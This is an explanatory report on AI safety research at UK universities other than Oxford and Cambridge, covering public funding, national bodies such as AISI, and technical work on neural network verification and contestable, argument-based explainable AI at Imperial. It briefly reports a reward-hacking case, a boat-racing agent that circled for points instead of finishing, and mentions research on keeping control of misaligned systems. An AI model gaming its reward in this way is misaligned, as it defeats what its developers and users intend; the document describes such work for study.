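# AI Safety Research at UK Universities Outside Oxford and Cambridge

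## The universities, the funders and six ideas of AI safety

AI safety research tries to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through error, misuse or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Oxford and Cambridge have some of the best-known groups in the UK, but a good deal of the work is done at other universities, including University College London (UCL), the University of Edinburgh, Imperial College London and King's College London. Researchers work in departments of computing, engineering, philosophy, law and war studies, and they mean different things by "safe". For example, a computer scientist at Imperial may want a mathematical proof about a piece of software, while a philosopher at Edinburgh may think the software matters less than who is accountable when it hurts someone. Some researchers do not use the name "AI safety" at all and prefer "trustworthy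 AI", "responsible AI" or "assurance".

### How the systems work

Much of the disagreement goes back to the way engineers make modern AI. Unlike ordinary software, a neural network doesn't follow rules written by a programmer. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total to the next layer, often after replacing a negative total with zero. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, a typical unit computes max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). A single unit can do very little, but large networks have billions of weights, and with the right ones they can recognise a face or translate a page.

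Developers find those weights by training the network. They start with random weights, run the network on an example, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and use calculus to work out which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. They repeat this millions of times. The resulting network often works very well, but its developers cannot tell from reading the weights what it will do with an input they have not tried.

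A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. After training on enough text, and some further training on how to respond to requests, it can answer questions, write code and operate other software. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time.

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system without giving it right answers to copy. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. Researchers long used it mainly for games and robots. Developers now also apply it to language models, with rewards based on people's ratings or on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Examples include a delivery robot and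 a language model that reads a bug report, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again. Mistakes are more serious in agents because an error at one step carries over into the next, and there may be no person checking between steps.

Robustness means behaving correctly when inputs change slightly or when someone chooses them to cause errors. Neural networks often lack it. Researchers have known since 2013 that a network that labels an image correctly can mislabel it after changes too small for a person to notice.

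Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. People outside the field easily confuse it with robustness. In a well-known example from 2016, OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to train a program to play a boat-racing video game, rewarding it for points. The program learned to score by steering the boat in circles and hitting the same few targets repeatedly, while crashing and catching fire, and it never finished the race. It did this reliably; the fault was in the reward, which did not match what the researchers wanted.

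### How the public pays for research

UK universities receive public money for research both as a block grant to each university and as grants for particular projects, for which researchers compete. UKRI calls this arrangement dual support in *Our organisation*.

The block grant follows a formula. In England, Research England pays it, and UKRI's *QR funding and the REF* put the total in 2024 at about £2 billion a year. Some £1.3 billion of that depends on the amount and quality of a university's research, as measured in the Research Excellence Framework, a national exercise that the funding bodies run every few years. More than 1,000 assessors, in 34 subject panels, judge universities' publications, the impact of their research outside academia and the environment they offer researchers. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own funding bodies, so Edinburgh's core money comes from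 the Scottish Funding Council. Universities have a lot of freedom in spending the block grant, and can use it to pay a professor's salary for decades whether or not the subject is fashionable. Because the money isn't allocated to particular subjects, it is hard to work out how much core funding supports AI safety.

Competitive grants are easier to trace. Teams write proposals, other experts review them, and the funder pays for the ones it ranks highest. The money usually lasts a few years and goes largely on salaries for junior researchers. Most of it comes through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that brings together seven research councils, Research England and Innovate UK, which supports companies. The councils divide subjects between them, from astronomy to medicine, as UKRI's *Our councils* sets out. The important ones for AI safety are the Engineering and Physical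 Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC).

The research councils are very unequal in size. UKRI has £38.6 billion to spend over the four financial years from April 2026, according to its *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. About £3.3 billion of it is for applicant-led research, where the researchers choose the subject themselves. EPSRC gets £1.17 billion of that, seven times AHRC's £167 million. Both councils also distribute money from other parts of the budget, so the ratio doesn't measure their funding for AI in particular, but it gives an idea of how much an engineer's funding prospects differ from a philosopher's.

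Elsewhere in the budget, the government's priorities come first, and AI is high among them. UKRI plans to spend nearly £1.6 billion on AI over the four years. Of this, £1.1 billion is for strategic government and societal priorities, rising from £143 million in the first year to £397 million in the last, and the rest is for supporting companies. The breakdown has a single line for AI, with no separate sum for safety. Researchers who want this money have to show that their project fits an available programme, which gives UKRI some influence over what counts as AI research and what researchers call their work.

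### From the Turing to the new laboratories

The Alan Turing Institute (the Turing) is the oldest of the national bodies discussed here, and UKRI's *The Alan Turing Institute* describes it as the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Five universities, Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick, created it with EPSRC in 2015. It covered only data science until 2017, when its remit grew to include AI on a government recommendation, according to the University of Manchester's *The Alan Turing Institute*. Eight more universities joined later. Neither Imperial nor King's was a founder, although people speak of the Turing as the place where British AI research meets. The institute has had a difficult few years. A review in November 2026 found "positive progress" on value for money, but Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) notes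 that some critics had wanted to close it.

In 2020 UKRI began its Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which paid universities to study machines that act with little human direction, such as drones, self-driving vehicles and care robots. Language models were not yet a public concern, and the researchers were thinking about crashes, regulators and whether a user could trust a robot. Many of the programme's groups and ways of thinking remain.

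Three years later, the government had shifted its focus to frontier models. In November 2023 it held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (both abbreviated to AISI). When the name changed, ministers said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber attacks and AI helping people make weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers who study unfair treatment by AI systems could reasonably conclude that their work fell outside AISI's remit.

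The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside government. It describes its job as giving ministers and officials a scientific understanding of the dangers that advanced AI may bring, and developing and testing ways to reduce them. Its staff test leading models, often before release, and advise ministers and allied governments on what they find. They also research how reliably AI systems behave as intended, how people could keep control of a somewhat misaligned system, cyber attacks, the safeguards that companies build in, and AI's influence on people's opinions. AISI reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. For comparison, AHRC has £39 million for applicant-led research across all arts and humanities subjects in 2026–27. In October 2026 the government promised AISI a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding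 to guard against AI risks*.

AISI works with universities mostly as a partner or funder. One of its funding schemes, the Challenge Fund, offers academics and non-profit organisations between £50,000 and £200,000 per project, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

In June 2026 EPSRC announced two AI research laboratories, which will share up to £60 million. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) gives the funding period as six years. UCL leads one laboratory and is a partner in the other, which Oxford leads. UKRI presents both mainly as a way to build new kinds of AI in Britain.

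A month later the Prime Minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for both UKRI and AISI. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, and UKRI now takes its spending plans to an enlarged business department (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). So AISI, which tests frontier models, and UKRI, which pays for most university research, answer to different ministers. It is too early to tell whether this will affect academics who deal with both.

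### Six ideas of what safety research is

If a hospital wanted to use a neural network to look for tumours in chest scans, researchers at these universities would help in quite different ways.

Some researchers at Imperial would try formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. For this network, the property might be that changing a scan's brightness, up to some limit, can't change the result from "tumour" to "no tumour". The method is attractive because a proof covers scans that no tester would have thought to try.

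Other researchers at Imperial care more about the system's reasons. They want it to explain its verdict in a form that a doctor or patient can dispute point by point, so that a good objection can change the outcome.

Safety engineers, at York and elsewhere, would treat the network as one part of a larger system that includes the scanner, the surrounding software and the radiologist. They would also consider how fatigue affects the radiologist and what happens if the power fails. They call their work assurance, which means producing evidence that justifies confidence in a system for a particular use. They present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the whole system is safe enough for that use, much as engineers do for railways and nuclear plants.

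Other researchers ask whether the hospital should buy the system at all, who gains from it, and who has to answer to the family when it misses a tumour. This work is called responsible AI and draws on philosophy, law and the arts. Edinburgh is a centre for it, and the University of Edinburgh (2025) describes its researchers and students as asking "not just whether we can do something, but if we should".

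If the hospital used a language model to write up the scans, it would need people who test such models and try to understand them. Edinburgh is also strong in this area, through its School of Informatics. Researchers there ask a model large numbers of questions to find where it fails, and some examine its internal workings to find out why. The work looks more like experimental science than mathematics, and researchers have to keep up with models that change every few months.

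The last idea is associated mainly with King's College London. Armed forces use AI to find targets, and governments may come to rely on it for advice in a crisis. Scholars of war and national security think an AI system could work exactly as its designers intended and still make war more likely, because of how a rival state interprets it or how little time it leaves leaders to decide. They contribute an understanding of strategy, much of it drawn from history and political science.

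The first five ideas are logically compatible, and a careful hospital could use them all. Researchers disagree about which of them addresses the most important dangers and about what counts as evidence. Someone who works on proofs will say that a thousand successful tests don't establish what will happen on the next input. A tester can reply that the systems people worry about are far too big for today's proofs. A philosopher of responsibility may think both have overlooked the decision to deploy the system.

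UCL's research on open-endedness is harder to place, because it could count as safety research or as capability research with a useful by-product, depending on what one thinks AI safety research is for. A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. Biological evolution is the usual comparison. Researchers pursue open-endedness to make AI more capable, for instance by having a program invent ever harder tasks for an agent to train on. They also say it bears on safety, partly because such a program can find failures that human testers would miss.

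Four disputes cut across all of these groups. The first is over what UKRI and AISI are actually paying for when they fund "safe", "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI, and which of the six ideas benefits. The second is over how much of the important work needs computing power on the scale that companies use to train frontier models, which no university could afford. The third is over whether the Turing, as a national institute, should serve the universities, the government or national defence. The fourth is over whether a logician at Imperial, a philosopher at Edinburgh and a strategist at King's belong to one research community, and whether they would gain much by joining one.

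## Proving what a neural network will do: verification at Imperial College London

Alessio Lomuscio, who leads the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab at Imperial, came to neural networks from logic. His doctorate, finished in 1999, was on formal reasoning about what agents know. He then spent years on model checking, in which a program examines every state a system can reach. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, he says he began working on machine learning in about 2015. He still wants to cover every case, which is much harder with neural networks.

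He thinks testing is not enough because an image can be altered in too many ways to check one by one. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each a brightness level from 0 to 255. If every number may move up or down by as much as two levels, which nobody would notice, there are up to 5^3072 versions of the photograph, a number with more than 2,000 digits. A tester could try a billion versions and still miss the one that an attacker finds, whereas a proof covers them all. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, finds that verification is the only technique it covers that can settle whether any input in a declared set would change a network's output.

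### A small proof

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. Suppose a network gives every possible label a score, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and answers with the label that scores highest. Take an input x₀ that it correctly gives the label c, and choose a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other label j, and for every x in which each number is within ε of the matching number in x₀.

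In the photograph example, ε is two brightness levels. The proof holds only for that photograph, and any other needs its own proof.

Most of a network's computation is easy to reason about because weighted sums are linear. The difficulty comes from the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative totals with zero. A unit is on when z is positive and off when z is negative. A unit that stays on for all permitted inputs, or off for all of them, is also linear and causes no difficulty. The hard units are the undecided ones, which are on for some permitted inputs and off for others.

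Suppose a tiny network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and the task is to prove that y is at most 1.5. The quickest method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value at each step. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim. To reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but interval bounds ignore the fact that both units receive the same x. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* calls this the dependency problem and warns that the error can become unmanageable as the number of layers grows.

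Splitting the problem into two cases repairs the proof. If x ≥ 0, the second unit outputs zero and y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, the first unit outputs zero and y = −x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every permitted x, so y never exceeds 1, let alone 1.5.

Each undecided unit can be on or off, so n of them can produce 2^n combinations. That is over a billion for thirty units, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. There is probably no general way around this. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester has shown how to turn a standard type of logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a ReLU network that can produce a certain output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which computer scientists have long doubted any program can do. Manino's networks are among the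 test problems described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

### Cutting down the cases

In practice most combinations turn out to be impossible or irrelevant, and a good verifier avoids looking at them. The approach that Lomuscio's lab developed begins by turning the network into a mixed-integer programme, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Industry uses such programmes for things like airline timetables, and good software for solving them already exists. Take an undecided unit whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output y needs one extra variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

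y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

With δ = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z forces y = z, so the unit is on. With δ = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, which forces y = 0, so the unit is off. Once every unit has its constraints, the software looks for the largest possible value of the final output. If that value is below the limit, the property holds. Otherwise, the input that produces it breaks the property and is called a counterexample.

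Solvers save a lot of time by first letting δ be any fraction between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier but the answer looser. For a single unit, the four constraints then give the upper bound y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). In the small example, this means ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the two are added, x cancels and the bound is exactly 1. The relaxed version therefore proves the property without splitting, because its bounds depend on x, while interval bounds are constants.

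For larger networks, the bounds are usually too loose to settle the question, so the solver has to split the problem using branch and bound. It first computes a loose bound for the whole problem and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise it picks an undecided unit, makes one sub-problem with the unit on and one with it off, and bounds each. It discards any sub-problem whose bound proves the property and splits the rest again. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) showed that the best verification methods of the time were all special cases of this scheme, differing in how they computed bounds and chose what to split.

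The lab's best-known tool, VENUS, reduces the splitting by using dependencies between units. The two units in the small example would have four on–off combinations if they were independent, but when the first is on, x is positive and the second must be off, so deciding the first also decides the second. A network with ten separate pairs of this kind would have 20 undecided units and about a million combinations, of which only 1,024 would need checking. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, built VENUS to find such dependencies automatically and prune the search. It can also split the range of inputs, and it tightens interval bounds by carrying formulas through the network instead of numbers. A year later Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Dependency-Based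 Branching*, used dependencies to choose which unit to split next. They reported a 145% performance gain over the best complete verifiers then available, on the fully connected ReLU networks from the first verification competition.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample, though this may take impractically long. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, since in the example they could only return "unknown" for a true property. The Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab's *Assured Autonomy* describes VENUS as both sound and complete.

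Soundness is also easier to establish for an algorithm than for the program that implements it. The mathematics normally assumes exact numbers, while computers round them, and verifiers have bugs like any other software. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT finished fourth overall even though the organisers counted 94 of its answers as wrong or missing a valid counterexample, compared with one for the winner. Ladner and colleagues want the competition eventually to require each tool to write out its proofs, which would let a separate program check them.

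### How much the tools can prove

That competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020 and gives the best picture of what verification can do. Its organisers run every tool on cloud computers that cost the same. Tools earn ten points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) found that the networks and the properties became larger and more complex each year. The 2026 problems ranged widely in size, as these four sets show.

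| Network | Parameters (weights and constants) | What the tools had to prove | Problems | Average time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for questions to chatbots | 4,000 | Reworded versions of a question stay in the same class | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice obeys set rules in given kinds of encounter | 186 | 116 seconds |
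| TinyImageNet photograph classifier | 3.6 million | The label survives small changes to the image | 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet16 photograph classifier | 138 million | The label survives a set of changes to the image | 18 | 20 minutes |

The ACAS Xu networks show how much faster verification has become. Each has 300 units and five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. When researchers first tried to verify them, some proofs took days and others never finished. The organisers now allow less than two minutes for each proof.

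α,β-CROWN, led by a team at the University of Illinois, won in 2026. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It computes linear bounds, like the one that made x cancel in the small example, very quickly on graphics chips, then uses branch and bound on what is left. Teams voted on which problems went into the main track, so 94% is not an estimate of how often verification would succeed on networks in everyday use.

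Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University in New York made it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. No Imperial tool took part, but Elena Botoeva, first author of the VENUS paper, entered one from the University of Kent, where she now works, and it came seventh. If two people with an AI model can nearly match the best verifier in two months, a university lab has less to gain from building another fast general-purpose one. It can contribute more by deciding which properties are worth proving and finding ways to state them for new kinds of system, as Lomuscio's recent papers mostly do.

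Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Lomuscio co-authored one such training method, which a researcher at RWTH Aachen University used to produce six image classifiers for the 2026 competition. Two of them were trained on 32-by-32 photographs to withstand changes of two brightness levels. The better one labelled 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66% both correct and robust. For the corresponding network trained to withstand eight levels, the figures were 57% and 35%. Ordinary training gets well over 90% of the same photographs right, so a developer who wants proofs has to accept more mistakes. Even then, 2,994 of 60,000 attempted proofs across the six networks ran past a limit of 1,000 seconds.

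### Aircraft, and agents with a memory

Aviation is a natural use for verification because regulators expect strong evidence before they let new equipment fly. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the lab's work on autonomous systems from 2018 to 2022. During that project, the lab worked with Boeing and used VENUS to analyse two neural-network systems that the company had developed. The lab published the study in 2021 as *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*.

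Lomuscio also founded a company, Safe Intelligence, in 2021 to sell this kind of analysis, and is its chief technology officer. The company raised £4.15 million in its first large funding round. Silverman reports in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI* that its software checks models and retrains them to be more robust, with possible uses in lending decisions and autonomous cargo aircraft. Safe Intelligence also helped pay for the computing in the 2026 competition.

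Safe Intelligence's most informative published work is with Joby Aviation, an American company developing electric air taxis. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to an image classifier when the camera moves. Standard robustness proofs handle this badly because they let each pixel vary separately. Turning a camera by one degree changes nearly every pixel, but in a coordinated way, so such a proof would have to cover a vast number of images that no camera could take. The researchers instead derived a formula for each pixel's value as the camera moves. They approximated the resulting curve from above and below with straight segments, shifted the segments outwards until they provably enclosed it, and passed these bounds to an adapted version of VENUS. The method works for flat surfaces such as road signs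 and runways.

For a network that reads handwritten digits, the team could certify 76% of test images when the camera turned sideways by up to one degree, 25% at up to five degrees and none at ten. For a network that reads traffic signs, it could certify none, though 178 of those checks ran out of time. The traffic-sign checks took nearly an hour and a half each on average, on a laptop. The team also examined a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible, which its developers had not trained for robustness. It could certify 16% of images when the camera shifted by up to ten centimetres, and 1% when the camera rotated by up to one degree. Part of the failure may lie with the method, whose bounds include some images that no real camera movement would produce, so the classifier does not necessarily get the uncertified images wrong. Even so, the results do not give an engineer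 enough evidence to certify it.

All of these proofs concern a single decision, whereas an agent makes many in a row. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025), a collaboration between Imperial and King's College London, covers agents whose networks keep a memory of earlier steps. It states properties in linear temporal logic, a formal language with words for "always", "eventually" and "until". This lets the researchers ask whether an agent will stay safe for ever, which no finite number of trial runs could show.

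To prove such a claim, they look for an inductive invariant, a set of situations that includes every starting point and that the system can never leave. If every situation in the set is safe, the system is always safe. One of their tests was a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. For an agent with two layers of 16 memory units, the program proved in under 12 seconds that the pole would never tip beyond a given angle. An agent with a single layer of 16 units failed the same test within three seconds. With a single layer of 32 units, two of the four checks exceeded the time limit of 10,000 seconds.

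These proofs take much longer as the number of steps grows. In a simulated moon landing, using a network with two layers of 32 units, the program took a tenth of a second or less to check the craft's tilt after one step and between 396 and 553 seconds after ten. This is a substantial improvement on the lab's previous method, which needed between 1,392 and 2,241 seconds for ten steps, but real agents take far more than ten steps. The proofs also apply only to a simplified physics, in which straight-line approximations replace the curved equations of motion. Several agents acting together have had even less attention, and the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI's *verification of autonomous agents in uncertain environments* calls this case "largely unexplored". A separate Imperial group, Formal Methods in AI, works on guarantees for reinforcement learning agents, including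 groups of them.

### Size, and the harms people fear

Nobody can verify a frontier language model in this way, though these are the models many people who worry about AI have in mind. The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions or more. Durand and colleagues, who include Lomuscio, write that complete verifiers are "limited to small networks". Some researchers accept weaker guarantees so that they can handle harder problems. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier from Vanderbilt University that can give a guarantee with a stated probability when a problem is too hard to settle with certainty. Such a guarantee may be useful, but it lacks the certainty that made proof attractive.

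Defining a small change to a sentence may be an even harder problem than size. Changes to a photograph can be measured by brightness, but words have no natural scale, and adding "not" to a sentence is a small edit that reverses its meaning. The chatbot filter in the table shows one way to handle this. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a tiny network with 128 hidden units classifies the lists, for instance by whether the person is asking if they are talking to a machine. Researchers draw a box around the lists for several rewordings of a question and prove that the tiny network classifies everything in the box the same way. Such a filter could screen what reaches a larger system. But the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

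Lomuscio is partly addressing the problem of size by working on larger und more complex models. He lists the verification of "multimodal and agentic AI" as his main theme since 2025, including models that combine images with text and models that control robots. The Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab now counts conversational assistants and agents that run business processes among its applications. It also looks for weaknesses in models, trains them to be robust and monitors them in use, which can help where a full proof isn't feasible. So far this is more a direction of research than a set of results, and the lab's proofs described above are for networks many thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. For now, a better answer to the problem of size is that many important networks are small. A regulator may reasonably want a proof of what an aircraft's collision-avoidance system does,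 for example.

A second objection is that most people fear that an AI system will deceive its users, help someone build a weapon or pursue the wrong goal, not that it will mishandle small changes to its inputs. A proof that the boat-racing program was robust would have shown only that it would keep circling when its inputs changed slightly.

The lab has moved some way beyond small pixel changes. Its work on camera movement is one example, and the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI lists another, a 2025 paper by Brueckner and Lomuscio on convolutional perturbations, such as blur. Verification can also check properties other than robustness, including some that are much closer to what people care about. The rules for ACAS Xu specify what advice a pilot should get in whole classes of encounter, and the pole-balancing proof concerns what an agent does over time. Tumlin and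 colleagues can check a form of fairness, for example that changing only an applicant's sex would never change a decision.

Still, someone has to write a property down as mathematics before a computer can prove it. That is possible for properties involving the angle of a pole or the sex of a loan applicant. Nobody knows how to write "does not deceive its user" as a set of inequalities, and a faster verifier wouldn't help. For business agents, a few lines of ordinary software around the model could often enforce the rules that are easy to state, such as a ban on payments above a certain sum without approval. Verification is most useful where engineers can say exactly what they want but can't get it by adding a simple check. This is true of much of aviation and robotics, where a proof can be strong evidence in a safety case.

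## Explanations that people can dispute: explainable AI at Imperial College London

While Lomuscio uses formal proof to rule out mistakes in advance, Francesca Toni, in the same department, focuses on catching them after a system makes them. Her group argues that a decision is safer if the person it affects can see the reasons for it, challenge one of them and change the outcome. That person often has information the system lacks, such as why they were out of work for a year.

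Toni formed the Computational Logic and Argumentation group (CLArg) in 2010 and holds a research chair in interactive explainable AI. The chair is named after the Royal Academy of Engineering and the bank J.P. Morgan. Explainable AI studies how to make an AI system's decisions understandable to people. In *Interactive Explanations for Contestable AI*, Toni (2024) gives three reasons not to trust a system whose workings nobody can see: it may rely on accidental features of its training data, someone may manipulate it, and it may be biased.

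### What it takes to contest a decision

In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) imagine a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment. Its system counts any career break as a gap in employment, so it refuses an applicant who took parental leave. An explanation tells the applicant how the system reached its decision. A justification gives a reason to think the decision acceptable, for example that people with career breaks miss more repayments. The bank could explain its rule accurately and still be unable to justify it. Contesting the decision means disputing it in a way that can change it.

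The applicant could object to the refusal, to the step from parental leave to "not continuously employed", or to the rule the bank applies to everyone. Objecting to the refusal requires no explanation, but the applicant can't object to the step without seeing it. Many common explanation methods only list the inputs that mattered most. A list with "career break" at the top would not show that the bank counts parental leave as a gap.

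The bank's system also has to take in the objection, assess its grounds and correct itself if the objection is good. EU data protection law already gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. Leofante and colleagues say that most AI research neglects the technical side of contesting decisions.

### Arguments with numbers attached

The group uses computational argumentation, which researchers developed in the early 1990s to help computers reason with conflicting information. An argumentation framework is a diagram of claims, with links showing which claims attack or support others. In the version the group mostly uses, each claim has a base score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is on its own. A fixed formula then calculates the claim's overall strength, taking into account the arguments for and against it.

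The usual formula, DF-QuAD, dates from 2016, and Toni is one of its inventors. It first combines all the arguments on one side. If their strengths are v₁ to vₙ, their joint force is

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ),

or zero if there are none. Two supporters of strength 0.5 therefore have a joint force of 0.75. Call the joint force of the supporters s, that of the attackers a, and the claim's base score b. The claim's final strength is

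b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is at least a, and b − b(a − s) if a is larger.

A claim with a base score of 0.5, one supporting argument at 0.8 and one attacking argument at 0.4 has a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7. If anything above 0.5 counts as true, the verdict is "true". If a user refutes the supporting argument, reducing it to zero, the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 and the verdict changes to "false". A weaker objection would also overturn the verdict. An attack of strength 0.5 would halve the supporting argument to 0.4, the same as the attacking argument, and the claim would fall to 0.5, which is not enough for "true".

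In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) applied this formula to arguments generated by language models. Their program asks a model for one argument for a claim and one against, asks it to score how convincing each is, and computes the verdict with DF-QuAD. It can also ask for arguments about those arguments. In one of their examples, the program rejected a true claim because the model had scored a fallacious argument against it at 0.9. Lowering the score to 0.5 corrected the verdict. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a web tool that lets users make such changes.

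Users can also argue with an ordinary chatbot, but they can't be sure what effect their objections will have. Freedman and colleagues proved that, under the DF-QuAD formula, raising the score of a supporting argument can never weaken a claim, and raising the score of an opposing one can never strengthen it. But the formula doesn't check whether an objection is valid. A loan applicant would have reason to set every argument against the loan to zero, so a bank would still need someone to rule on objections, as it does with complaints now.

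### How accurate the verdicts are

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set covers common misconceptions, one requires multi-step reasoning, and one comes from medical exam questions. They compared the method with asking the model directly, asking it for a confidence score, and chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for two OpenAI models, where the method used one argument for and one against each claim.

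| Claims and model | Direct question | Chain-of-thought | Arguments, with the model also scoring the claim | Arguments, with the claim starting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 78 | 79 | 81 | 74 |
| Several steps, GPT-4o mini | 77 | 75 | 74 | 66 |
| Medical, GPT-4o mini | 74 | 72 | 71 | 62 |
| Medical, GPT-4o | 85 | 85 | 83 | 74 |

The better argumentative version is about as accurate as the alternatives, so users lose little accuracy by choosing a method whose verdicts they can dispute. The models tested are now old, and the group's 2026 experiments use newer but fairly small ones. It is unclear how the method would compare with a direct answer from a current frontier model.

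Correcting one verdict doesn't stop the program from making the same mistake in the next case. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) address this by having a language model write general arguments once and reusing them across cases. They tried it on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The model generated arguments for and against nine treatments from four clinical guidelines and attached conditions to each argument, such as the patient scoring below 50 on a standard scale of everyday functioning. For each new patient, the program keeps only the arguments whose conditions hold. A doctor who corrects an argument for one patient therefore corrects it for every later patient to whom it applies, and a mistaken correction would spread in the same way.

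The researchers tested the program on 360 invented patients and took the right answers from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The best version matched 88% of those answers, while language models that scored each treatment directly matched 86% to 88%. The measure was lenient, since a score of 0.6 counted as matching both "recommended" and "maybe recommended". Some versions matched far fewer answers, and the worst matched only 44%, probably because a flaw in a general argument affects every patient.

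### Where the scores come from

The main objection is that users can see the formula and the base score the model gave each argument, such as 0.8, but not why the model chose that score. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which uses the same kind of framework to check descriptions of company data, warns that the framework does not determine the base scores. It adds that the final strengths are not calibrated probabilities, so a claim at 0.7 is not necessarily 70% likely to be true.

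In the more accurate argumentative version, the model also scores the claim itself before considering any arguments. The table shows that starting the claim at a neutral 0.5 instead lowers accuracy by seven to nine percentage points. Some of the method's accuracy therefore comes from a score that the model gives no reason for, so a user can overwrite it but can't really argue with it.

Language models are also not especially good at this kind of scoring. *ArgBench* (2026) tested five families of models on 46 argumentation tasks and found that judging the quality of arguments was the hardest skill for them. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) found that simply asking the model for a score worked better than considerably more complex methods.

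The group has had more success with training. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on whether the final verdicts were right, and started every claim at 0.5. On 750 claims, split evenly between true, false and uncertain, it got 68% right, compared with 59% for untrained scores and 66% for the best method without arguments. On a second set, of real-world claims, it beat the untrained scores but not the best method without arguments. So arguments alone can determine a verdict without much loss of accuracy.

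But this scorer had become worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Its agreement with a ranking made by other language models fell from 0.88 before training to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Extra training on rankings raised agreement to 0.92, but accuracy on the 750 claims fell back to 58%. A score can apparently lead to the right verdict without being a sensible judgement of the argument.

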